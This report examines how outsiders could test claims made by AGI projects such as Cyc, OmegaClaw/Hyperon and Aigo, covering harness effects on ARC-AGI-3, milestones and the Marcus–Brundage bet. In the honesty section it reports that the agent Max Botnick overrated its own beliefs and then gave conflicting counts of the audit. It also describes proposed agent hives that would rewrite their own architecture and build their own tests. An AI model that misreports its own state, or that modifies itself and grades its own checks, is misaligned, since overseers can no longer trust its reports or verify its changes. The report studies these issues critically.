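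To repeat a result, an outsider also needs the exact version of the program, the knowledge it contained at the time, the test questions, the settings and a record of any help from people. A project could leave out all of these even if it published all its code. Cycorp could let outsiders check a result while keeping its code private.

### How to examine a system without seeing inside it

Suppose Cycorp wanted to show that Cyc's general knowledge helps it learn a new subject, and agreed to have Cyc tested on a short guide to beekeeping. Project Halo already had most of what such a test needs.

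Cycorp and an outside examiner would first sign an agreement stating the claim to be tested, the number of questions, the pass mark and the rival systems. The agreement would also commit the examiner to publishing the result, whatever it was. Cycorp could have two weeks to check the report for trade secrets and add a reply, but it could not veto publication or remove a failure.

Cycorp would then spend an agreed number of hours encoding the guide, and freeze the system. It could publish a cryptographic hash of the frozen system to prove later which version took the test. A hash is a short code that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file would almost certainly change the code, but nobody can work out the contents from the code. The examiner could publish a hash of the questions at the same time, so neither side could replace anything without being detected.

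Someone who had not seen Cyc's rules would write the questions and keep them hidden until after the freeze. Any retest would need new questions, because Cycorp's staff could otherwise write rules for the ones Cyc had missed, as Teknowledge and SAIC were allowed to do between test and retest.

The system would run on a machine with no network connection, so that the examiner couldn't copy the software to another computer and nobody could send Cyc an answer from outside. Cycorp could bring its own encrypted computer and take it away afterwards, provided the examiner disabled its network connections and watched it throughout. If the system normally consults a language model, the model would have to run on the same machine, and rivals should have access to it too.

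An outside operator would enter the questions. Halo was weakest here because each team translated the questions into its own formal language, and a clever translator can do part of the system's reasoning. A committee checked for this, but it would be better to train two outsiders in the language and have them translate the questions separately. If Cyc gave different answers to the two versions, that would show that its score depended on the translator.

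The operator would log every question, answer, delay, crash and restart. OpenHalo's server crashed during the Halo examination because of a memory leak, and Vulcan restarted it. Without a log, one observer might describe such a restart as trivial and another as a complete failure. Cycorp could keep the detailed traces of Cyc's reasoning private but let the examiner inspect a random sample of them under a confidentiality agreement. If each assertion carried its entry date, the examiner could count the answers that depended on assertions the staff had added for this test.

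The most informative part would be a second run, in which Cycorp removed most of Cyc's everyday knowledge, kept the new beekeeping material and whatever the program needs to work, and had it answer the same questions again. If the complete system scored 70% and the reduced one 68% on 200 questions, the gap could easily be due to chance, and Cycorp would have little evidence that the common-sense knowledge it built over forty years had helped. A drop from 70% to 35% would be strong evidence that it had, unless the drop came from broken rules that refer to the removed concepts. Giving the engineers a few days to repair those rules would reduce that risk.

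Halo cost roughly $10,000 per page for each team, or about $700,000 for the 70 pages, mostly because people had to encode the textbook. A small company could start by testing abilities its system already has, which would need no new encoding, and pay only for the questions, the operator and the marking.

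## Architectures that contain a language model

Anyone can download the code for Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, but the agents that its developers now build with it also rely on an off-the-shelf language model. If such an agent gives an impressive answer, the model might have given the same answer by itself.

### Hyperon and OmegaClaw

Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) explain in *OpenCog Hyperon* that Hyperon follows principles similar to OpenCog's. Its shared store of knowledge is the AtomSpace, a graph whose items, called atoms, can represent facts, goals or parts of programs. Programs in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, are also made of atoms, so a running program can examine and change itself.

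OmegaClaw is an agent written in MeTTa. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recalls challenging Patrick Hammer, ONA's lead developer, to improve on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work continuously and operate a computer. Hammer's first version had a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa. The control loop is still about that long, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a setup guide from Fetch.ai.

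OmegaClaw has a working memory, a long-term memory, the AtomSpace and two formal reasoners. One reasoner is based on Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL), the logic behind NARS, and the other on Probabilistic Logic Networks. The language model reads messages, chooses what to do next, writes the replies and decides when to call a reasoner.

Goertzel's full design, PRIMUS, includes many more parts, such as programs that evolve and economic rules for allocating attention. OmegaClaw has few of these parts so far, so testing the current agent would not test PRIMUS.

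### One request, step by step

In one of the guide's sample requests, the user asks OmegaClaw to search the web for recent trends in quantum computing, summarise them and remember the result. The loop first assembles a prompt for the language model. The prompt contains the request, a list of skills with the command for each, the most recent 30,000 characters of history and the results of the last skills the agent used.

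The model outputs a search command and a search phrase. A two-line MeTTa function passes the phrase to a Python program, which sends it to a separate search agent and waits up to a minute. The search returns at most five results, and the Python program passes on each one's title, address and first 200 characters.

On the next turn, the loop puts these results in the prompt. The model writes a summary and issues commands to store it and send it to the user. If the user asks about it the next day, a memory search can return up to 20 items for the model to use in its answer. The loop normally runs for up to 50 turns after a message and then wakes every ten minutes, so the agent can return to unfinished work.

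This request doesn't need a formal reasoner. If the user asked how well the articles supported some claim, the language model could translate the articles into logical statements, and NAL would calculate the claim's frequency and confidence, as in ONA. The reasoner does the arithmetic reliably, but the language model classifies which articles support the claim. In Project Halo, engineers translated the questions into logic, and a committee checked that they had not included part of the answer. A language model could make the same error when translating, because it may already know the answer.

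Programmers also supply some of the apparent intelligence. OmegaClaw's stock-analysis skill labels an indicator "BUY" if its latest value is higher than the one before and "SELL" if it is lower. A few lines of ordinary code produce these signals, but a user who receives a dozen of them might credit the agent with financial judgement.

### A conversation about honesty

Goertzel's most detailed evidence for OmegaClaw is a conversation with an agent called Max Botnick. Goertzel had used several language models to write a 30-page mathematical paper on when honesty benefits an intelligent agent. Max objected that its proof assumed an agent could detect its own dishonest beliefs. Max cited an earlier audit in which it had overrated itself in five of seven beliefs, and had found out only when a colleague named Kevin challenged them.

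Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about scheduled audits, in which θ measures how much hidden dishonesty the audits expose. If θ is zero, even an enormous penalty for dishonesty won't help, because the agent can't avoid faults it can't see. Max then applied the theorem to its own history and estimated θ at about 0.286 with Kevin's help, since Kevin had caught two inflated beliefs out of seven. Max had earlier written that Kevin's challenge exposed five. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and only a record of the original audit could resolve the discrepancy.

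Goertzel writes in his subtitle that the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly". When he asked a few days later, Max replied that it had built and validated several pieces of audit code but was not yet running them in its continuous loop.

The objection may still have been good, and Goertzel thought it improved the paper. But he took part in the conversation, chose to publish it and judged the replies himself, so it was not a controlled test. He says that Max is not human-level AGI and has only a thin symbolic layer on top of ordinary language models, but he finds that such agents have more of "a there there" than a chatbot or a standard OpenClaw agent.

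A controlled test could give OpenClaw the same language model, paper and notes about the audit as OmegaClaw. Each system would try 20 times, and mathematicians would grade the objections without knowing which system wrote them. If OpenClaw found the gap in the proof as often as OmegaClaw, there would be no reason to credit Hyperon's memory or reasoning with the discovery.

### Agents that extend themselves

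After the AGI-26 conference, Goertzel proposed a more ambitious use for OmegaClaw in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*. Groups of these agents, which he calls hives, would read research papers, program the ideas in them and add the results to their own architecture. He writes that the team is already trying preliminary versions. He thinks current systems may be able to do a significant part of the work needed to make themselves more general, and he expects a "striking explosion" in capability within three to twelve months. People around SingularityNET are also spinning out a company, BGI Labs, to expand the work and sell products based on it. The chapter list for *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with Shapira, gives Goertzel's date for AGI as 2029.

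He also says nobody has yet demonstrated the hypothesis that each improvement will help produce the next. The agents might remain too unreliable at programming, for example, or the new parts might not work well together.

Outsiders can inspect much of the software. OmegaClaw's core code is on GitHub, along with a ready-to-run package, and SingularityNET has released the Hyperon framework, including the AtomSpace and MeTTa, according to IT Brief Australia. The language model is often less open. OmegaClaw can use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers, and these companies may update or withdraw their models. An outsider repeating an experiment would also need a copy of the agent's memory, since a fresh OmegaClaw has none of Max's history.

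As of October 2026, neither SingularityNET nor BGI Labs appears to have published a scored test of OmegaClaw. Goertzel writes that while working out the improvement loop, he and his colleagues realised they did not yet have the tests it would need. In each round of the loop, a hive would add one mechanism, such as a new way of directing attention, compare the new version with its parent under matched conditions, and then keep the mechanism, set it aside or reject it.

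The proposed tests cover ten areas, including mazes, software, mathematical proofs, robotics and social interaction. Some trials would compare frozen versions to see which makes better decisions immediately. Others would start two versions from the same saved state, give them the same experiences and measure how fast they learn and how much they forget. A hive that adds several mechanisms would test them separately and in every combination. Examiners would keep some task generators hidden until the code is frozen.

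Goertzel also wants to check the tests themselves. Narrow programs would provide baselines, and random or memorising agents would show whether a task was too easy. The scorer would have to mark down a hive that sent ten times as many messages for the same result. If an agent got lost in a maze, examiners could give it a perfect map. If it then found its way, its own map had been the problem, but if it stayed lost, its planning would more likely be at fault.

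Goertzel still thinks that 20 mechanisms together might achieve something that no 19 could, but he now expects a good mechanism to improve many measures before the others are in place. A project that never showed such gains would therefore have failed by its own standard. This is a much better basis for judging progress than his advice in 2011 not to worry much about intermediate results. He also lists results that would not be enough, including "one impressive demonstration", which would rule out his conversation with Max.

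The plan's weakness is that the hives would build the tests and the narrow rivals as well as the new mechanisms. If all three came from the same language model, they could share its blind spots. Outsiders could reduce this risk by writing the hidden tasks.

### Separating the model from the architecture

Goertzel's method of testing mechanisms in every combination would also work with the language model as one of the factors. Suppose a project runs an older and a newer model, each in a plain harness and in its full architecture. A harness is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. These scores are invented:

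| | Plain harness | Full architecture | Gain from architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
| Newer model | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Gain from newer model | 30 points | 24 points | |

Averaged over the two rows, the architecture adds 9 points. Averaged over the two columns, the newer model adds 27. The interaction is

66 − 60 − 42 + 30 = −6 points.

If the project had used the older model last year and switched to the newer one this year, its score would have risen from 42% to 66% without any change to the architecture. The project could truthfully announce that rise, but all 24 points would have come from the new model, and the architecture's own contribution would have fallen by half.

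The negative interaction might mean that the newer model can do some of the architecture's work itself. It might also arise because the newer model leaves fewer tasks unsolved. The architecture lowers the older model's failure rate from 70% to 58%, a 17% reduction, and the newer model's from 40% to 34%, a 15% reduction. By that measure, it is almost as useful with the newer model as with the older one. The project should therefore publish all four scores, not only the interaction.

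If the project had also revised its architecture during the year, it would need to run last year's version with the new model to measure how much the revision helped. OmegaClaw's provider and model are settings, so swapping models should not require much new programming.

The plain harness should have the same tools, budget and access to past information as the full architecture. Otherwise the experiment may measure the drawbacks of a bad harness.

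### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can affect performance. The test is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. People can solve every game. The score takes into account how many actions a player needs compared with people, so a player that relies on long trial and error scores lower than one that understands the game quickly.

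GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was puzzling, because the model had beaten far more complicated video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its earlier moves and brief notes about them, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

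OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI had an interest in the result of its own experiment, but the settings contain no hints about the games and are the same ones it uses in its products.

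MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* says that ARC Prize called the result "real and useful" but kept it separate from its verified scores, for which every system used the same simple interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether that interface was fair, because it may have lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had.

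By the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize was ready to test it both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
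|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs at different levels of reasoning effort. The adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 61.5 points with effort set to none. Raising effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 with the adapter, which already scored close to 100% at no effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

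TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a comparison many reports made, because the two scores come from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra's lead over Sol is still very large, at 54.9 points. The published figures also can't fill a two-by-two table of model and harness, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's scores come from the semi-private set.

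ARC Prize concluded that the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize now reports results from both, with labels. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

These results raise the score that a hand-designed project has to beat. If a team had put Astra inside its own architecture and scored 95%, it could have advertised a 32-point gain over the Standard harness. But Astra scored higher than that with OpenAI's ordinary context settings, which don't rely on any theory of how the mind works.

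Adding more software doesn't always help. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, one prize-winning entry included a lot of extra software, but its best run had all of it switched off.

### Part of the intelligence, or help from people?

A supporter of Hyperon could argue that removing the architecture before a test makes no sense, because the architecture is part of the intelligence being tested. Nobody would assess a person's reasoning with their memory disabled. OpenAI's experiment partly supports this argument, since Sol looked much less capable when it could not access its earlier reasoning.

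A critic could answer that the people who designed the architecture may have solved part of the problem in advance. A maze-solving program inside the harness would raise an agent's score on mazes, but the credit would belong to whoever wrote the program. But when Astra could run code in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, it wrote its own maze solver, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. If a language model can build such tools when it needs them, a hand-designed architecture has to offer more than those tools.

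According to MINT Research, François Chollet excludes harnesses that people made for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every customer if testers report them and the cost. This rule is consistent with his measure of intelligence and works well for retained reasoning. It is harder to apply to OmegaClaw, which runs general reasoners alongside specialised skills such as stock analysis.

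Testing the frozen system on unfamiliar kinds of task would help show which reading is right. The test would compare it with the same language model in an ordinary agent program with the same tools, budget and amount of stored text. Suppose OmegaClaw led by 20 points on tasks its developers had prepared for, but by only 1 point on new kinds of task chosen by outsiders. Most of its advantage would then come from the developers' preparation. If it led by 12 points on both, there would be a good case for calling the architecture part of a general intelligence.

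Replacing the language model would show whether what the agent learns is stored outside the model. Experimenters could have an OmegaClaw agent learn a series of jobs over three months, then replace its model and give the agent a new but related job. They would compare it with a fresh OmegaClaw agent and with an ordinary agent that can search a text record of the three months, both using the new model. If the experienced agent learned faster than the fresh one, its stored experience was useful with the new model. If it also beat the agent with the text record, that would be evidence that Hyperon's way of storing and using what it learns has an advantage over text search.

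## Milestones that an outsider can check

Replacing an agent's language model after three months would test whether its knowledge is stored outside the model, but not whether the agent reasons like a person or whether last year's changes to its architecture helped. Laird and colleagues urge researchers to state an explicit claim before running an experiment, because the claim determines what the experiment should vary and measure. They distinguish four claims that people make about systems meant to reach human-level intelligence.

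### Four claims and the experiments that fit them

The most modest claim is that a system can do something, such as learn a card game from written rules. One properly recorded run supports this, but a claim that the system can do it reliably needs many runs. Either way, the claim is only that this design is one way to produce the behaviour. A claim that every intelligent system must have some property is much bolder. Newell and Herbert Simon made such a claim when they argued that general intelligence requires a system that manipulates symbols. No demonstration could prove it, but a single intelligent system without the property would refute it.

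Developers most often claim that a change has improved their system or let it solve more problems. Laird and his co-authors cite the move from version 7 to version 8 of Soar, which made Soar more robust and better at learning. To support such a claim, developers have to run the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same programmed content. The comparison should cover a range of tasks, since a change that improves planning may make something else worse.

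To test a claim that one system outperforms another, evaluators need some way to equalise the preparation that went into each, which proved very hard in the AMBR project. Somebody outside both teams should choose the tasks.

Developers may also claim that a system behaves like people, but equal scores aren't enough to support this. Suppose a program and a typical child each get 70 questions right out of 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss only about 9 of the same questions. If they both miss the same 25, those questions may be hard for both for similar reasons, provided that unrelated programs don't miss them too.

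Most AGI projects don't need a system that reasons like a four-year-old, so they would do better to claim that theirs answers as many questions as four-year-olds do.

### Generality, robustness, instructability and taskability

Solution time and quality are easy to measure, but Laird and colleagues note that projects usually make claims about more abstract properties, which the field still needs methods to measure. Four of the properties they define are especially relevant to AGI.

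| Property | Definition, as a question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | How well does the system behave across a wide range of tasks and domains? | Outsiders choose 40 tasks from eight domains and count the domains in which it reaches a set standard |
| Robustness | How do its speed and quality change when the task changes or knowledge is missing? | Delete a random fifth of the relevant facts and run the test again |
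| Instructability | How well does it accept knowledge from another agent? | Someone who has never seen the code teaches it a new game, and examiners record the teaching time it needs |
| Taskability | Can it understand and start a new task? | Count how many of 50 new requests it begins correctly with no change to its code |

Generality is the hardest to measure because there is no agreed way to tell how different two tasks are. Forty tasks might all turn out to be forms of sorting. Examiners could count two tasks as one if the same short program does both, which would at least remove the obvious duplicates.

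A robustness score needs a baseline. Suppose a system answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and each answer depends on three stored facts. If a tester deletes a fifth of the facts at random, the chance that all three remain is 0.8³, or about 51%. A system that couldn't work around a gap would therefore get about 41 questions right. If it still gets 65, it is probably inferring some of what it has lost.

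Instructability and taskability overlap, but a system can have one without the other. A robot that learns chess from a teacher is instructable, because it acquires new knowledge. A robot that can already sort and count is taskable if it can turn a request like "line up the mugs by size and count the blue ones" into a plan without learning anything new. In 2009 most systems could pursue only the tasks their programmers had given them. Language models now accept new tasks in plain English, so a hand-designed system that does the same is catching up.

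### What a checkable milestone contains

No result could disprove the prediction "Our system will soon learn games the way people do." A project could instead promise that by 30 June 2027 its system will learn at least eight of ten card games invented by an outside examiner. A game would count as learned if, after an hour of teaching, the system won at least half of 100 matches against adults who had received the same hour of teaching.

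Setting a date and a pass mark in advance prevents the project's team from repeatedly postponing the verdict or deciding afterwards that six games were enough. Because the examiner invents the games, programmers can't prepare the system for them.

Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares forecasts that define what they predict with forecasts that don't. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but gives no definition. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute specifies how a system must compare with leading professionals and how much it may cost. Benaich's report has a good rule for grading its predictions, which is that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. It graded two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But nobody can apply the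 rule to "AGI 2027" without first choosing a definition.

The adults provide one baseline for the card games. The other should be the best language model available on the day of the test, because a model chosen when the project sets the milestone may soon be out of date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most forecasters, including superforecasters with excellent records, had expected slower progress than occurred.

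The project would also log everything its staff did between the start of teaching and the last game. If an engineer changed the code after the third game, the remaining games would no longer test the same system. The examiner would record and publish the score, even if the system learned only two games. Registering the milestone publicly in advance would make it obvious if the project quietly dropped it.

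### Evidence from weakest to strongest

Few projects can meet all these conditions at once, so readers need to know how much weight to give results that meet only some. The list below orders results from weak evidence to strong, based on how easily a system without the claimed ability could produce them.

1. A demonstration chosen by the project, such as Goertzel's conversation with Max. The system did something impressive at least once, but viewers can't tell how often it failed.
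2. A test that the project writes and scores, such as Aigo's memory test. The failures now count, but the staff know which questions suit their system.
3. A public test that the project runs itself, such as AlexNot's on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Outsiders wrote the questions and rivals have scores on them, but developers could study the questions beforehand.
4. A held-out test that outsiders run and score, such as the Project Halo chemistry examination. The staff can prepare for the subject but not for the exact questions.
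5. A held-out test with baselines and ablations. Examiners can now see whether the architecture was responsible for the score, or whether a simpler system with the same knowledge would have done as well.
6. An independent replication, in which a second team writes new questions and gets a similar result. It guards against luck and against mistakes by the first examiner.

The quality of the work can matter more than its place on the list. For example, VERSES's own ablations of AXIOM are more informative than a careless outside examination would be. A second examiner can still replicate a closed project's results by testing the same frozen version, although nobody outside the project could rebuild the system.

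### A protocol for the four-year-old claim

Aigo's claim to have reached roughly the language and reasoning level of a three- or four-year-old currently rests on tests that the company hasn't published. A stronger test could begin with an agreement between the company and an outside examiner on five families of task:

- ordering, such as working out who is shortest when Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal
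- cause and effect, such as what happens to a tower when someone removes the bottom block
- changing rules, such as sorting cards by colour and then by shape
- other people's beliefs, such as where a girl will look for chocolate that her brother moved while she was out
- new words, such as picking out the "daxes" after hearing that a dax is any animal with stripes

The belief question is a standard one in child psychology, because most three-year-olds get it wrong and most five-year-olds get it right.

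The company would freeze its system, and the examiner would then write 20 new questions for each family. Each question should use a different short story. If all 20 belief questions were about moved chocolate, the system could answer them all with one trick, and the test would contain far fewer than 100 independent questions. Two people would mark the answers against a key without knowing who gave them.

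The examiner would also recruit 100 children at each of ages three, four and five. Because 100 questions are too many for a four-year-old, each child would answer 20, four from each family. Each question would then get answers from 20 children of each age. The children would hear the same words that the system receives as text, with no pictures.

Besides a current language model, the examiner should test a small model trained only on the text of the company's lessons. If the small model did as well as the company's system, the lessons would explain the result and the architecture would deserve little credit. The examiner should also test a program that only matches words, to show how many questions need no reasoning.

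The pass mark depends on the children's results, so the parties would agree on a rule beforehand. The lower end of the system's 95% interval must be above the four-year-olds' average, and the system must get at least 10 questions right in every family. Without the second condition, it could pass by answering four families perfectly and failing the fifth completely. These results are invented:

| Who takes the test | Correct out of 100 |
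|---|---|
| Word-matching program | 31 |
| Small model trained on the lessons | 48 |
| Three-year-olds, on average | 52 |
| Four-year-olds, on average | 70 |
| The company's system | 80 |
| Five-year-olds, on average | 84 |
| Current language model | 98 |

A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true success rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

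[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 100, this gives (0.819 ± 0.081) ÷ 1.038, or roughly 71% to 87%.

The system narrowly passes, because its interval starts at 71%, just above the 70% pass mark. With 78 correct answers it would have failed, since the interval would have started at 69%. The result doesn't show whether the system is better or worse than the average five-year-old, because the children's average of 84% lies inside the interval. A set of 400 questions would narrow the interval to about 76% to 84%. The scores for each family are much less certain, since 16 correct answers out of 20 give an interval of 58% to 92%. The children's average is also an estimate, so a margin of one point is a good reason to repeat the test.

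The language model's score of 98 would rule out any claim that the system leads the field. The 32-point gap between the system and the small model would be more interesting, because both had learned from the same lessons. This gap would be good evidence for the architecture unless the company had also given its system knowledge that wasn't in the lessons.

### How much each result should change a sceptic's mind

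Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that a system can answer unfamiliar questions about as well as a four-year-old. A project whose system has this ability can nearly always stage a good demonstration, but so can most projects whose systems lack it, because they can choose the questions. A system without the ability would rarely pass the held-out test. The table gives invented probabilities for each result.

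| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Sceptic's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstration | 95% | 80% | 5.9% |
| No good demonstration | 5% | 20% | 1.3% |
| Held-out test passed | 80% | 4% | 51% |
| Held-out test failed | 20% | 96% | 1.1% |

The figure for passing the held-out test comes from Bayes' rule:

0.05 × 0.80 ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.040 ÷ 0.078 ≈ 51%.

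The demonstration raises the estimate by less than one percentage point. Ten independent demonstrations would raise it to about 23%, but a team that can stage one for a weak system can probably stage ten, so the sceptic's estimate should hardly change.

The estimate after a pass on the held-out test depends heavily on the 4% chance that a system without the ability would pass. If the questions had leaked, that chance might be 20%, and a pass would raise the estimate only to about 17%.

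A replication by a second examiner would help more than another run by the first. Whatever misled the first examiner might still mislead the second, so suppose a system without the ability would have an 8% chance of passing again. If a system with the ability still had an 80% chance, a second pass would raise the estimated probability that the system has the ability from 51% to about 91%.

### Aigo's forecast

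Voss writes that his team of 12 has identified tasks for about 50 more people, and that with them it could reach full adult-level AGI within 18 to 24 months. He defines the goal unusually clearly, and an examiner could turn his definition into a test. The system should run on one off-the-shelf computer and learn any cognitive task that a smart, educated remote worker can learn, with no more material, help or time than the person needs.

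The forecast is hard to check because it depends on the company hiring 50 people. Voss was writing around the start of 2026, when the company was looking for a partner. If it had hired all 50 immediately, the forecast could have been checked between mid-2027 and early 2028. If it never hires them, the forecast can never be checked. If it hires 30, or takes three years to hire 50, the company can say that the condition was not met. Estimates of this kind are common in engineering and not dishonest, but an investor would have to fund the whole project to find out whether this one was right.

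The forecast does contain an estimate that outsiders could check sooner. A team of 62 working for 18 to 24 months would put in 93 to 124 person-years, while Voss says it took less than 10 person-years to reach the level of a three- or four-year-old. At its present size, the team could do about a tenth of the planned work in a year. If the company published its list of tasks with an estimate for each, outsiders could check whether the first tenth took about as long as expected. Early tasks may be easier than later ones, but a large overrun on them would be a bad sign.

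The company could also set milestones for its learning method without hiring anyone. Voss expects the system to learn more autonomously as its "age" rises, until it can study largely unaided, so the staff hours needed to teach each new concept should fall from one level to the next. If concepts at the four-year-old level took two hours each to teach and those at the five-year-old level took three, the system would be depending more on its teachers, regardless of its test scores. The examiner should choose which concepts to count, since the company could otherwise pick easier ones for the later levels.

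### Goertzel's dates

Goertzel's forecasts give dates for AGI but lack the other parts of a milestone. An early OpenCog roadmap listed full human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021. In 2024, he thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. The version of Goertzel's (2026) *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* that IT Brief UK (2026) published gives his best guess as 2027 or 2028. The chapter list of Shapira's interview gives 2029.

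Forecasters can reasonably change their forecasts as evidence comes in, and a best guess leaves room for error. But a reader can't score these forecasts properly without a probability for each date and a test for AGI. They are also mostly about the field. In the January article, Goertzel names Hyperon as one of several approaches that might produce the breakthrough, so another team could prove his date right without providing any evidence for his architecture.

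Another of Goertzel's predictions for 2026 was that AI would contribute to long-unsolved mathematical problems, possibly including the Clay Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI has since proposed a proof about fluid flow that concerns one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, though the AGI Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. If it holds up, Goertzel deserves credit as a forecaster, but it wouldn't be evidence for Hyperon. He also predicted AI art whose novelty would be "unmistakable" but didn't name anyone to judge it.

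He hopes for a striking explosion in capability within three to twelve months, as OmegaClaw agents improve their own architecture. That would make a better milestone for Hyperon. The improved agent would have to beat a frozen 2026 copy on hidden tasks by September 2027, with both using the same language model. The project could also name in advance two components that should produce a larger gain together than the sum of their separate gains. Hyperon could fail either test long before 2029.

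### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage made a bet in December 2024 that meets many of the conditions for a milestone. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four are tasks that ordinary adults might manage, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film or learning a new video game within hours. Two require expert ability, and four are at the limits of what the most capable people can do, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book.

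A panel acceptable to both men will decide the result. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task at modest cost, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Few AGI projects set such an allowance for human help, though it is useful.

The terms still leave a lot to the judges. "Pulitzer-caliber" is a matter of taste, and the judges may give credit for a task that nobody has attempted if they think AI could have done it. The task of translating mathematical proofs into formal logic originally covered any proof. After a mathematician raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas, all of which the system must translate correctly. They also planned to limit how many extra pages it could read but left the number to be announced. Clarifying a test before the deadline is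 sensible if both sides agree and the changes are public, as they were here.

Brundage has staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. If money were his only consideration, Brundage would need to think he had at least a 91% chance of winning to accept those terms. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters give him a 17% chance. A well-specified milestone makes a disagreement this large visible, and one side will turn out to have been badly wrong.

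Marcus also made an interim forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. In September 2026, Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reported Marcus's estimate that GPT-6 Astra might solve one or two of them. He has a stake in the outcome, so his estimate can't replace the panel's verdict.

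The bet concerns the whole field, and a hand-designed system is unlikely to manage eight of the tasks soon, but a project could adopt one of them. The video-game task would suit an architecture meant to learn quickly, if an examiner supplied new games and the project agreed to the same limits on cost and help.

### Gaming and basic research

A published target can distort the work it is meant to measure. Laird and colleagues warn that judging systems only by concrete measures of behaviour may push research towards engineering optimisations. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add that benchmarks can often be gamed and that even impressive results on individual tasks are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

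Hidden questions and a log of human help make a milestone harder to game, but a team that knows the five families in the four-year-old test can still write rules for them. The examiner could add a sixth family after the freeze and report its score separately. If the system scores 80% on the announced families and 35% on the new one, while four-year-olds score about 70% on both, its developers probably tailored it to the announced families.

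Marcus also agreed that success on eight of his ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. This is compatible with his position because strong evidence can fall short of proof, and the judges may consider how general the successful systems are. Passing any other milestone can also fall short of proof. For example, passing the four-year-old test would support a claim about reasoning on simple verbal questions, but the company would need other tests to support a broader claim.

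Fixed milestones may also penalise basic research. A team exploring a new form of memory may not know what it will find, and a funder who demands a higher score every year will probably get small improvements to familiar methods. This is a serious objection to basing funding only on milestones, but a weaker one to using them at all. Researchers can explore freely for most of the year and set a milestone only when they want outsiders to believe a claim. The milestone can also be about a mechanism, such as showing that the new memory halves the practice needed for a second task. If it doesn't, the team has learned something, and a sensible funder might well pay for the next attempt.

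Hand-designed projects have a particular reason to accept some tests of this kind. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu themselves described the field's complex architectures as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". A project has even less reason to be exempt when its developers say the basic research is over. Voss writes that Aigo is past the research stage and "in full development mode", with no fundamental theoretical or technical problems left, so his company should be able to say what its system will do next and by when.
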